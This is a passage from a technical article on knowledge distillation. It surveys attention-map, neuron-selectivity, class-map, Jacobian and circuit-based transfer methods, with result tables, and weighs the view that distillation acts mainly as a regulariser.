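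Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested four pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. In all four, students learned more from attention maps than from FitNets-style hints, which contain the full activations. In one pair, the student's error rate was 8.77% without a teacher, 8.51% with hints and 7.93% with attention maps. Soft targets reduced it further, to 7.41%, and beat attention maps in two of the four pairs. On ImageNet, where the researchers had failed to get any improvement from soft targets, attention maps from a ResNet-34 reduced a ResNet-18 student's error rate from 30.4% to 29.3%. The teacher's error rate was 26.1%.

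### What each neuron responds to

Adding up the channels hides differences between them. Huang and Wang (2017), in *Like What You Like*, show one neuron that responds to a monkey's face and another that responds to written characters. Their method, neuron selectivity transfer, treats each channel's normalised map as one sample from a distribution and trains the student to match the teacher's distribution. If $t_i$ and $s_j$ are the maps of the teacher's and student's channels, the loss is

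$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NST}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{C_T}\sum_{i=1}^{C_T}\phi(t_i) - \frac{1}{C_S}\sum_{j=1}^{C_S}\phi(s_j)\right\rVert^2.$$

The function $\phi$ determines which properties of the distribution the loss compares. If $\phi$ leaves each map unchanged, the loss compares average maps. After a ReLU, this is the method of Zagoruyko and Komodakis with $p=1$, apart from normalisation. The version that performs best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 instead multiplies the activations at every pair of locations, which produces a Gram matrix of locations within an image. An average map may show responses at a wolf's ears and tail, and the Gram matrix also shows whether the same neurons respond to both.

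Huang and Wang distilled a ResNet-101 teacher into a smaller network on ImageNet, then used each student as the basis for an object detector.

| Student's training signal | ImageNet error rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.74% | 75.6 |
| FitNets-style hints | 25.30% | 76.6 |
| Attention maps | 25.10% | 76.5 |
| Neuron selectivity | 24.82% | 76.8 |
| Soft targets | 24.56% | 76.0 |
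| Soft targets and neuron selectivity | 24.34% | 77.2 |

Soft targets were the best single signal for classification and the worst for detection. Huang and Wang attribute this to the lack of spatial information in class probabilities. They also suggest that soft targets failed in the earlier ImageNet experiment because the ResNet-34 teacher was too weak.

### A map for every class

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation*, objected that nobody had explained what role these maps play in classification. They use a different kind, the class activation map, which has an exact relation to the output. Many convolutional networks average their last feature grids $f_j$ over all locations, then compute each class's logit as a weighted sum of the averages. The order of these two steps doesn't matter. Taking the weighted sum first gives a map for each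 class $k$,

$$M_k(x,y) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, f_j(x,y),$$

and the average of that map is the logit. If the map for "cat" contains 6, 2, 0 and 0, the logit for "cat" is 2, and three quarters of it comes from the first location.

Students learned by matching the teacher's normalised maps for every class, without labels or logits. A ShuffleNetV1 student reached 76.17% on CIFAR-100 with maps from a ResNet-50, compared with 70.5% from ordinary training. With maps from a weaker teacher, whose accuracy was 72.34%, it reached only 72.47%. Students could also classify images from classes missing from their training data, much like the digit recogniser trained without any 3s.

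Guo and colleagues found that students didn't need precise maps. When they replaced every value with 1 or 0, depending on whether it was above a threshold, accuracy fell by less than a point. Blurring the maps helped small students. One student's score rose from 67.92% to 72.45% when the maps were averaged from 8 by 8 locations down to 2 by 2. Guo and colleagues conclude that the useful information is where the important regions are.

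The experiment doesn't isolate position as cleanly as they suggest. They normalise the maps to hide the category, but normalisation removes only a map's magnitude. A map that is positive everywhere stays positive, so it still indicates to the student that the teacher's logit for that class is above zero.

Class maps combined with labels worked much better than the older attention maps when the teacher and student had different designs. A MobileNetV2 student scored 64.6% without distillation. With a ResNet-50 teacher, it scored 58.58% using attention maps and 71.36% using class maps. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student scored 71.26% with class maps and 71.70% with decoupled soft targets.

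### Attention and values in MiniLM

In a transformer, each attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with every token's key gives the attention weights, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form, with vectors of width $d$,

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

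In the sentence about the ferry, the row of $A$ for "it" might put 0.8 on "ferry". That number determines how much of the value of "ferry" goes into "it", but not what the value contains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, therefore also copy the relations between values,

$$R = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

which record how similar the tokens' values are. For a text of $n$ tokens and a layer with $H$ heads, the loss is

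$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(A^T_{a,i}\,\|\,A^S_{a,i}\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(R^T_{a,i}\,\|\,R^S_{a,i}\big)\Big].$$

Both $A$ and $R$ have one row and one column per token, whatever the width of the network, so the student can be narrower than its teacher without a projector, but it needs the same number of heads. The value relation is a Gram matrix passed through a softmax, so MiniLM is partly a relational method applied to the tokens of a single text.

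MiniLM copies only the teacher's last layer, whereas TinyBERT copies attention and hidden features layer by layer. The table gives average scores on three language tasks for students of BERT, all trained on the same data.

| Layers in the student | Soft targets | TinyBERT's method | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 78.1 |

Copying MiniLM's two signals at every layer, rather than only at the last, lowered these averages by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Leaving out the value relations lowered the six-layer student's scores by 1.4 points on question answering and 1.3 on MNLI. Attention weights alone were therefore an incomplete signal, even though they are part of the computation.

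### A student that receives only attention

All the MiniLM students learned from values as well as attention. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tested transferring attention patterns alone. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Only attention moves information between patches, so a student can copy how information moves without copying the features.

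The teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned, without class labels, to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and it learned to classify ImageNet from labels. In one version, Attention Copy, the teacher processes every picture alongside the student, which uses the teacher's attention maps in place of its own. In the other, Attention Distillation, the student computes its own maps and a loss pulls them towards the teacher's, so it doesn't need the teacher after training.

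Training from scratch gave 83.0% accuracy, and fine-tuning all of the teacher's weights gave 85.7%. Attention Copy reached 85.1%. Attention Distillation matched fine-tuning at 85.7%, although the student received none of the teacher's features. Attention from an untrained teacher reduced accuracy to 72.7% with copying and 76.3% with distillation. The benefit therefore depended on what the teacher had learned, not just on constraining the student.

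Li and colleagues then checked whether the student had rebuilt the teacher's features. As measured by CKA, the student's features differed from the fine-tuned teacher's about as much as those of a network trained independently from scratch. The student and teacher also made different mistakes, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 86.3%. This is the best evidence for the attention view, because the student gained the benefit of pre-training while learning its own features.

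The signal was still large, at about 10 million numbers per picture. Copying maps from later layers helped more than copying them from earlier ones, and the last 15 of the 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit. Students also did well when they copied only the teacher's queries and computed their own keys (85.6%). But a student trained to match the queries through distillation reached only 81.3%, worse than one trained from scratch, possibly because it is hard to learn useful keys while the queries are still changing.

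Transferring attention worked less well when the data changed. With a teacher pre-trained on COCO, a different set of photographs, Attention Copy reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, hardly better than training from scratch, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. Attention Distillation also did worse than fine-tuning at classifying plant and animal species, on unusual test pictures and in object detection.

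| Test | From scratch | Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species, iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7 | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| Species, iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3 | 74.1 | 79.9 |
| Difficult photographs, ImageNet-A | 32.0 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Artistic renditions, ImageNet-R | 51.9 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| Object detection, COCO | 39.1 | 43.6 | 46.3 |

On all of these tests, the student did better than a network trained from scratch. But its equal score on ImageNet had hidden the loss of something in the teacher's features that helped with less familiar pictures.

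### Teachers whose attention does harm

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of models. Students taught by seven of the families did better than models trained from scratch. Students of the other four (DINOv2, a variant of DINOv2, CLIP and BEiTv2) did worse, by up to 5.1 points. Training these students for 100 passes over the data instead of 20 did not help, nor did using a different loss, and giving the attention loss more weight made them even worse.

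The cause was a difference in design. DINOv2, for example, has a component called LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each block by learned factors. The standard student lacks it, and matched DINOv2's attention almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the students, with random initial values, attention from all four families helped. The components didn't improve the students by themselves, and adding LayerScale without a teacher lowered a small student's accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%. Attention patterns may therefore need the right surrounding architecture, even between two vision transformers. Architectures without attention present a further problem.

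Another of their experiments challenges the idea that attention is the main thing a vision transformer learns. They initialised students with the teacher's weights for either the attention blocks or the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process patches separately. With a DeiT teacher, student accuracy was 66.0% with neither, 71.7% with the attention weights and 77.7% with the MLP weights. Copying the MLP weights also worked better with DINOv2 and CLIP teachers, whose attention weights lowered student accuracy. But copying weights is a different test from copying attention patterns, because the copied weights operate on the student's own features, which are initially poor.

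### Attention to pictures in multimodal models

*CompoDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used attention to diagnose a failure in models that answer questions about pictures. The teacher's language model had 4 billion parameters and the students' had 1.8 billion. An existing distillation method, LLaVA-KD, raised the student's average on general questions from 54.9 to 61.6, close to the teacher's 62.6. On compositional reasoning, which requires understanding how objects relate to one another, the student's score rose only from 60.7 to 61.5, while the teacher scored 70.3.

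Distillation made the student's attention over the picture more like the teacher's in the middle layers when the models answered general questions, but not when they answered compositional ones. For example, given the sentence "A woman is on the table", the student attended to irrelevant parts of the picture.

CompoDistill adds a loss on the attention paid to image tokens in the middle layers. If $\tilde A_j$ is the relevant part of the student's attention matrix at layer $j$ and $\bar A_j$ is the average over a group of neighbouring teacher layers, the loss for $k$ layers is

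$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\big(\bar A_j,\ \tilde A_j\big).$$

The student also uses the teacher's adapter, the component that converts image features into vectors the language model can process. The full method raised the compositional reasoning score to 66.7, while the score on general questions stayed at 61.9. With the adapter but no attention loss, the compositional score was 63.8, so the attention loss accounts for about half of the improvement over the undistilled student.

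Kim and colleagues also tried changing a distilled student's attention without retraining it. Averaging the student's attention with the teacher's slightly improved its results on one compositional benchmark, but replacing it entirely with the teacher's made the student slightly worse. They think the teacher's attention didn't fit the student's features. Like the results with DINOv2, this suggests that attention patterns are useful only to a network whose features suit them.

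### Whether the maps show what a network uses

A common objection to attention maps is that they may not show which parts of the input affect the answer. In the two-channel convolutional example, all of the activation at the top-right location comes from the first channel. If the next layer ignores that channel, the location has no effect on the output, but the attention map still gives it 0.44. Zagoruyko and Komodakis acknowledge that their method assumes large activations are important. Transformers have a similar problem, since a token with an attention weight of 0.8 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero.

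Class activation maps avoid part of the problem because they add up exactly to the logits. But by the last layer, the features at each location depend on a wide area around it, so these maps still don't identify which pixels are responsible for the logits.

A map can highlight the right part of an image and still be a poor teaching signal. Guo and colleagues trained students on maps from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining classifiers. The maps highlighted the relevant regions for the target class, yet the students scored only 10% to 15% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Qin and colleagues measured how well teachers' attention located the main object in a picture. DINOv2 scored higher than DeiT (69.8 against 51.6), yet it harmed its students while DeiT helped them. Adding the missing components to students of CLIP and BEiTv2 improved their accuracy but made their attention worse at locating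 objects.

The objection therefore undermines the explanation that students improve because they learn to attend to the right object. It is a weaker objection to using attention as a training signal. In Attention Copy, the student computes its answer with the teacher's attention patterns, so their effect on its accuracy doesn't depend on whether a person can interpret them.

### Matching input gradients

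Gradients offer a more direct measure of what a network responds to. The Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input value. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proposes matching derivatives as well as outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f_S(x) - f_T(x)\rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert J_S(x) - J_T(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

Suppose the teacher computes $x^2$ and the only training example is $x = 1$. A student that outputs 1 everywhere matches the teacher at that point, but at $x = 1.1$ the teacher outputs 1.21 and the student outputs 1. A linear student that also matched the teacher's slope of 2 would output 1.2. Matching slopes lets the student learn from each example how the function behaves near that point, which should help most when examples are few. In the experiments in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, the gains were clearest with little data, and *Global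 Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) notes that distillation was among the tasks that benefited.

For a classifier with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the full Jacobian has about 150 million entries per image. Sobolev training can reduce the computation by drawing a random direction at each step and matching only the projection of the Jacobian onto it.

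*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) interprets the method as a way of adding noise to the training data. Let $\xi$ be random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every input value. Near $x$, each network is approximately linear, so $f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\xi$. Averaging over the noise removes the terms that contain $\xi$ only once, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\lVert f_S(x+\xi) - f_T(x+\xi)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert f_S(x)-f_T(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_S(x)-J_T(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

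Matching Jacobians is thus roughly the same as matching outputs on many slightly altered copies of each example. This makes gradients weak evidence for a separate view about where knowledge lies. Two networks with identical outputs everywhere also have identical gradients, so a defender of the functional view can treat gradient matching as a more efficient way to copy the function. It may be more efficient, since *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) reviews a proof that derivative information speeds up training by making the loss easier to minimise.

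Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested a cheaper version that matches the gradient of the loss, a single number for each input value. On CIFAR-10, their small student had these error rates:

| Training method | Needs a teacher | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 13.5% |
| Keep gradients small | No | 12.5% |
| Match the teacher's gradients | Yes | 12.1% |
| Soft targets | Yes | 12.1% |
| Make gradients consistent under mirroring | No | 11.8% |
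| Match activation-based attention maps | Yes | 11.2% |

Keeping the student's gradients small gave most of the benefit of matching them to the teacher's, and making them consistent between an image and its mirror image worked better than either. The figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, much of the improvement may have come from smoother or more symmetrical behaviour that the student could learn without a teacher. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* also acknowledges that, for transfer to a new task, distillation still performed far worse than starting from a pre-trained network.

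### Copying a circuit

A more recent approach is to try to copy the components that perform a particular computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside networks, call such a group of components a circuit. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) uses circuits that earlier studies had identified in Llama 3 models. One of these circuits tracks where objects are. Given a text in which the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, the model should complete a sentence about the contents of Box C with "keys".

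The method has to determine which attention head in the student corresponds to which in the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues disable one head at a time by replacing its activations with their average, then measure the model's accuracy. They pair heads with similar effects, where the effect of a student head $h_s$ is $P_S - P_S(h_s)$ and that of a teacher head $h_t$ is $P_S - P_T(h_t)$. Here $P_S$ is the student's normal accuracy, and the other two terms are the accuracies without the head in question. Since both effects use the student's normal accuracy, it cancels:

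$$\big|\big(P_S - P_S(h_s)\big) - \big(P_S - P_T(h_t)\big)\big| = \big|P_T(h_t) - P_S(h_s)\big|.$$

The rule therefore compares the accuracy that remains after a head is removed, rather than the accuracy lost. A student head whose removal reduces accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70 could be paired with a teacher head whose removal reduces it from 0.85 to 0.70. This is one reason to agree with Wadhwa and colleagues that the pairing is heuristic.

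Training then uses both the teacher's answers and a loss of $1 - \text{CKA}$ for each pair of heads. It updates only the heads in the student's circuit, 11% to 15% of the total. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In the second task, the model must identify what a character in a story believes when an object has moved without their knowledge.

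| Student's training | Object tracking | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Soft targets, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers and whole-layer CKA | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers and CKA with random pairs | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher's answers and CKA with matched pairs | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher (for comparison) | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Random pairing left the students worse than they had been before training. In the earlier BERT experiments, by contrast, matching layers in reverse order worked nearly as well as matching them in the right order. This may be because the layers of a transformer all add to the same running total, while individual heads perform different functions. If so, heads would be a better place than layers to look for the steps of a computation.

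Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether a 1-billion-parameter student had adopted the teacher's way of tracking objects. In the heads that retrieve the answer, attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on the teacher's answers alone. They also measured each head's causal contribution to the answer. The rank correlation of these contributions between paired student and teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. These internal changes were much larger than the gain in performance. The student scored 0.77 on object tracking, compared with 0.76 with soft targets.

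Circuit distillation works only if the teacher's weights are available, someone has already found the relevant circuit, and the student already has a weak form of the ability. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend it for adding a single, well-understood skill, and ordinary distillation for producing a generally capable small model.

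## The view that distillation regularises more than it transfers

Sceptics suspect that soft targets help students mainly by reducing overfitting, as any other regulariser would. Their case began with students that appeared to have nothing to learn from their teachers. In the gradient experiments, keeping a student's gradients small gave most of the benefit of matching them to a teacher's.

### Students that beat identical teachers

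Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, gave students the same architecture and training images as their teachers, but new random starting weights. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet students trained only on the teacher's outputs beat their teachers at all four sizes tested. If distillation only copied the teacher's knowledge, these students could at best have equalled their teachers. Adding the correct labels to the loss made the improvement smaller. The effect was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

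Two controls tested how much of the improvement came from dark knowledge, the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes. One kept the teacher's largest probability but shuffled the others, so that the fox's 0.20 in the cat example might go to the rabbit. The other used only the correct labels but gave more weight to examples on which the teacher was confident. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-100.

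| DenseNet | Teacher | Student: teacher's outputs | Student: shuffled outputs | Student: confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

Shuffling destroys the information about which classes resemble each other, yet students kept between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on those resemblances, although three of the four networks lost most of the improvement.

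The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes a born-again model that predicts the forces between atoms with about 10% less error than a teacher with the same architecture. This happened only when the researchers also varied the loss-term weights during training, so the new schedule may account for part of the improvement.

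### Weak teachers and label smoothing

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, tested whether students can benefit from teachers weaker than themselves. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 for one epoch, reaching a test accuracy of only 15.48%. With this network as its teacher, a MobileNetV2 student improved from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18 teacher raised the student's accuracy to 71.05%, only 0.40 percentage points higher. A ResNet18 student also improved, from 75.87% to 77.28%, with MobileNetV2 as its teacher.

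Yuan and colleagues explain these results by comparing distillation to label smoothing, a standard regulariser that moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. If $y$ is the correct label written as a distribution, $u$ gives the same probability to every class and $p$ is the teacher's output, the two training targets are

$$(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p.$$

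With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing gives the correct class a target probability of 0.901 and every other class 0.001, which discourages the student from being overconfident. Distillation at temperature 1 is the same procedure with the teacher's distribution in place of the uniform one. At higher temperatures the equivalence is no longer exact, but the teacher's distribution becomes more uniform.

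They then replaced the teacher with a formula. This "virtual teacher" gives 0.99 to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the others, and a high temperature softens the result. It contains no information about which classes are similar. These are the students' accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Student | Labels only | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
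| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 69.32% | 70.88% | 71.05% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 70.83% | 72.09% | 72.05% |
| ResNet18 | 75.87% | 77.26% | 77.36% | 77.19% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.15% | 79.07% | 79.22% | 78.84% |

The virtual teacher matched or beat the trained one for three of the four students. Yuan and colleagues conclude that regularisation is at least as important as the similarity between classes.

The badly trained ResNet18 is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. With 100 classes, 15% accuracy is fifteen times better than guessing, so the network may already have distinguished vehicles from flowers. The students also learned from the correct labels, which limits the harm a bad teacher can do. In the born-again experiments, weak teachers sometimes harmed their students. A DenseNet's error rate was 24.93% when it was taught by a small network with an error rate of 30.05%, compared with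 17.69% after ordinary training.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) raises a more direct objection by testing teachers trained with label smoothing. In one experiment, smoothing gave the teacher a slightly lower error rate than dropout, another regulariser, but its student did much worse, with an error rate of 0.91% against the teacher's 0.59%. If soft targets helped only by smoothing, it would be hard to explain why smoothing the teacher made its targets so much less useful. Soft labels also "can leak held-out teacher knowledge", according to the subtitle of *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), and a uniform distribution could not produce that effect.

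### Regularisers that contain information

Soft targets can reduce overfitting precisely because of what the teacher has learned. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain this mathematically, starting from the point made earlier that a label is a random draw from an input's true class probabilities. Let $p^*_k(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $\ell_k(x)$ the student's loss if it does. What training should minimise is the average loss over all possible inputs and labels,

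$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Big].$$

A training label replaces the sum with a single term. Suppose 80% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show cats and 20% show foxes, and the student predicts exactly those probabilities. Its loss is 0.22 when the label is "cat" and 1.61 when it is "fox", although its prediction is equally good both times. A teacher that supplied the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.50 every time. In general, the variance of the loss splits into two parts:

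$$\text{Var}\big[\ell_y(x)\big] = \text{Var}\Big[\sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}(\ell_y(x)\mid x)\big].$$

The second part is the randomness of the labels, and an ideal teacher removes it. The student then has less noise to overfit.

Real teachers only estimate these probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the error in estimating $R$ with the distillation loss on $N$ training examples. Their bound has a variance term that shrinks as $1/N$ and a second term that grows with the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. When they distilled ResNets of various depths into an 8-layer student on CIFAR-100, deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probability estimates got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

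On this account, the choice between regularisation and transfer is partly a false one. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) likewise treats soft labels as supervision and regularisation at the same time. Fang and colleagues make the connection explicit with Bayesian statistics, in which a regulariser corresponds to a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data. They describe a prior over the student's predictions $q$ that favours the teacher's:

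$$f(q) \propto \prod_k q_k^{\lambda p_k}, \qquad -\log f(q) = -\lambda\sum_k p_k \log q_k + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is the usual distillation loss. The prior contains almost no knowledge if $p$ is uniform, but it can contain a great deal if $p$ comes from a good teacher. Distillation can therefore be a regulariser whether it transfers a little knowledge or a lot, and finding out how much requires comparing the student with its teacher.

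### Why students fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues made that comparison in 2021. They began with an easy case, LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. The teacher, trained on only 200 images, was about 85% accurate. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for several hundred thousand images, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. As expected of such a close copy, the student was no more accurate than the teacher.

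For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, by contrast, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with synthetic images added to the training data.

The student could have represented its teacher's function exactly, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure. Making the student larger also had very little effect on fidelity when the teacher was an ensemble. Stanton and colleagues found similar problems with a different architecture, on ImageNet and in classifying film reviews.

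Another possible cause was that the student saw too few of the teacher's outputs, or the wrong ones. Changing the data helped a little, but agreement never rose much above 85%. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, agreement was 84.5% when the images were cropped and flipped in the ordinary way, and 86% with the best of many other alterations. Students of an independent teacher often agreed with the ensemble almost as well as its own students did. Stanton and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the ensemble on one part. Students trained on the ensemble's outputs for the other half agreed with it more, but were less accurate, than students that reused its training images.

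The main problem was optimisation, because students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. Under the heaviest distortions, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of those images. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes over the data and only 83% after 5,000.

For identical networks, at least one perfect solution exists, namely the teacher's own weights $\theta_T$. Stanton and colleagues therefore started students part of the way there, at

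$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R,$$

where $\theta_R$ is a set of random weights. Up to $\lambda = 0.25$, training settled on a worse solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. At $\lambda = 0.375$, agreement suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights with which the teacher had begun its own training made no difference to fidelity. Students agreed with the teacher on about 77% of test images with or without this head start, though their hidden features were slightly more similar.

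These experiments are evidence against the claim that distillation normally copies the teacher's function. They don't show that the teacher's outputs lack the information needed to copy it, because a student that matched those outputs existed but training didn't find it.

### What an ensemble has to teach

Fidelity is most valuable when the teacher is much better than the student would be by itself. When Stanton and colleagues used ensembles as teachers, student accuracy tended to rise with fidelity, and the most faithful student was also the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best matched how often it was right.

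Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer an explanation based on "multi-view" data, in which each class has several features, each sufficient to identify it. KDnuggets' *Microsoft Explores Three Key Mysteries of Ensemble Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a car, which a network can recognise by its headlights, wheels or windows. A network that learns to recognise cars by their wheels soon classifies almost every training image correctly, and after that the hard labels barely change it. A network with different starting weights might learn to use headlights instead. Each network fails on cars when the feature it learned is hidden, while the ensemble can use both features.

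The ensemble's soft targets can pass these features on. If a car's headlights resemble a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a small probability, and a student has to detect the headlights to reproduce it. For a simple network and idealised data, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single model has an error rate of about $0.5\mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the data. The ensemble and a student distilled from it both have error rates of at most $0.01\mu$. A student distilled from a single teacher of the same design has an error rate of at most $0.26\mu$, because it combines the features it learns itself with those its teacher learned. Born-again networks are therefore not necessarily evidence against transfer, since two networks of the same design may learn different features.

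On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-28-2 scored 76.4% by itself, 78.1% after self-distillation and 79.0% after distillation from an ensemble of ten, which itself scored 81.1%. The ensemble was a better teacher than a single network in all six architectures tested, but self-distillation gave 66% to 93% of the gain from ensemble distillation, so sceptics can point out that the better teacher added little. Other results support the idea of shared features. Combining ten students of the ensemble gave 80.4%, only slightly more than one student alone, which suggests that they had learned much the same features. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) similarly found that an ensemble of successive born-again networks did worse than an ensemble of independently trained ones.

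### Thousands of students and a teacher that knows nothing

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis ran the largest test of the sceptical view in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025, revised 2026). They trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with two controls. The first control had the same starting weights as the teacher but learned from labels alone, with the data in a different order. The second, which they call random control distillation, replaced the teacher's output with a uniform distribution. They count knowledge as transferred only if, on most similarity measures, the student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are.

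The table shows the distilled student's disagreement with its teacher when the teacher has 90% of the weight in the loss. The accuracies are the best obtained with teacher weights of 10%, 50% and 90%. Teacher and student have the same architecture except where the table notes a smaller student.

| Data | Disagreement: first control | Disagreement: distilled | Accuracy: first control | Accuracy: distilled | Accuracy: uniform target |
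|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet, distorted images | 19.6% | 13.6% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4% | 23.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Urban sounds | 19.2% | 18.0% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
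| Shakespeare | 24.6% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Shakespeare, smaller student | 25.2% | 21.4% | 57.1% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Transfer was weakest on images and strongest on text. In five of the eight cases, the uniform target gave higher accuracy than the real teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation acts less as knowledge transfer than as a data-dependent regulariser. The ImageNet result doesn't fit this conclusion well, since the teacher improved accuracy by 2.3 points and the uniform target by only 0.4. Of these image experiments, it is the closest to ordinary practice, with a strong teacher and a smaller student.

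The teacher transferred almost nothing on undistorted TinyImageNet because it classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with near certainty, so its soft targets at temperature 1 were practically the same as the labels. Distorting the images prevented the teacher from memorising them, and transfer increased sharply. Hinton and colleagues had introduced higher temperatures to deal with overconfident teachers, but Mason-Williams and colleagues tried them only on ImageNet and Shakespeare, where the higher temperatures reduced transfer.

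### What the uniform target changes

The uniform target removes everything specific to the teacher, including which wrong classes are plausible and how difficult each example is. As Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it equivalent to label smoothing. But it also changes how strongly the student is regularised. For the 200 classes of TinyImageNet and a teacher weight of 90%, the combined target for the correct class is

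$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{200} = 0.1045,$$

whereas with the almost certain teacher it is close to 1. Such extreme smoothing reduced accuracy to 58.0% on ordinary images and 40.0% on distorted ones. At a weight of 10%, the smoothing is mild and slightly beneficial. Comparing a student of the real teacher with one trained on the uniform target therefore changes two things at once, the information in the target and the amount of smoothing.

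The control shows that a student can often gain as much accuracy without a teacher. But two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so this doesn't show that distillation improves students for the same reason. On undistorted TinyImageNet, distillation didn't improve accuracy at all, so there was no gain to explain.

A better control would keep the smoothing the same and remove only the information. The shuffled outputs in the born-again experiments come closer to this because they keep the same probability values. But they also keep the teacher's top class and its confidence in each example, so the improvement that remained after shuffling could still include some transfer.

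### Copying the teacher's mistakes

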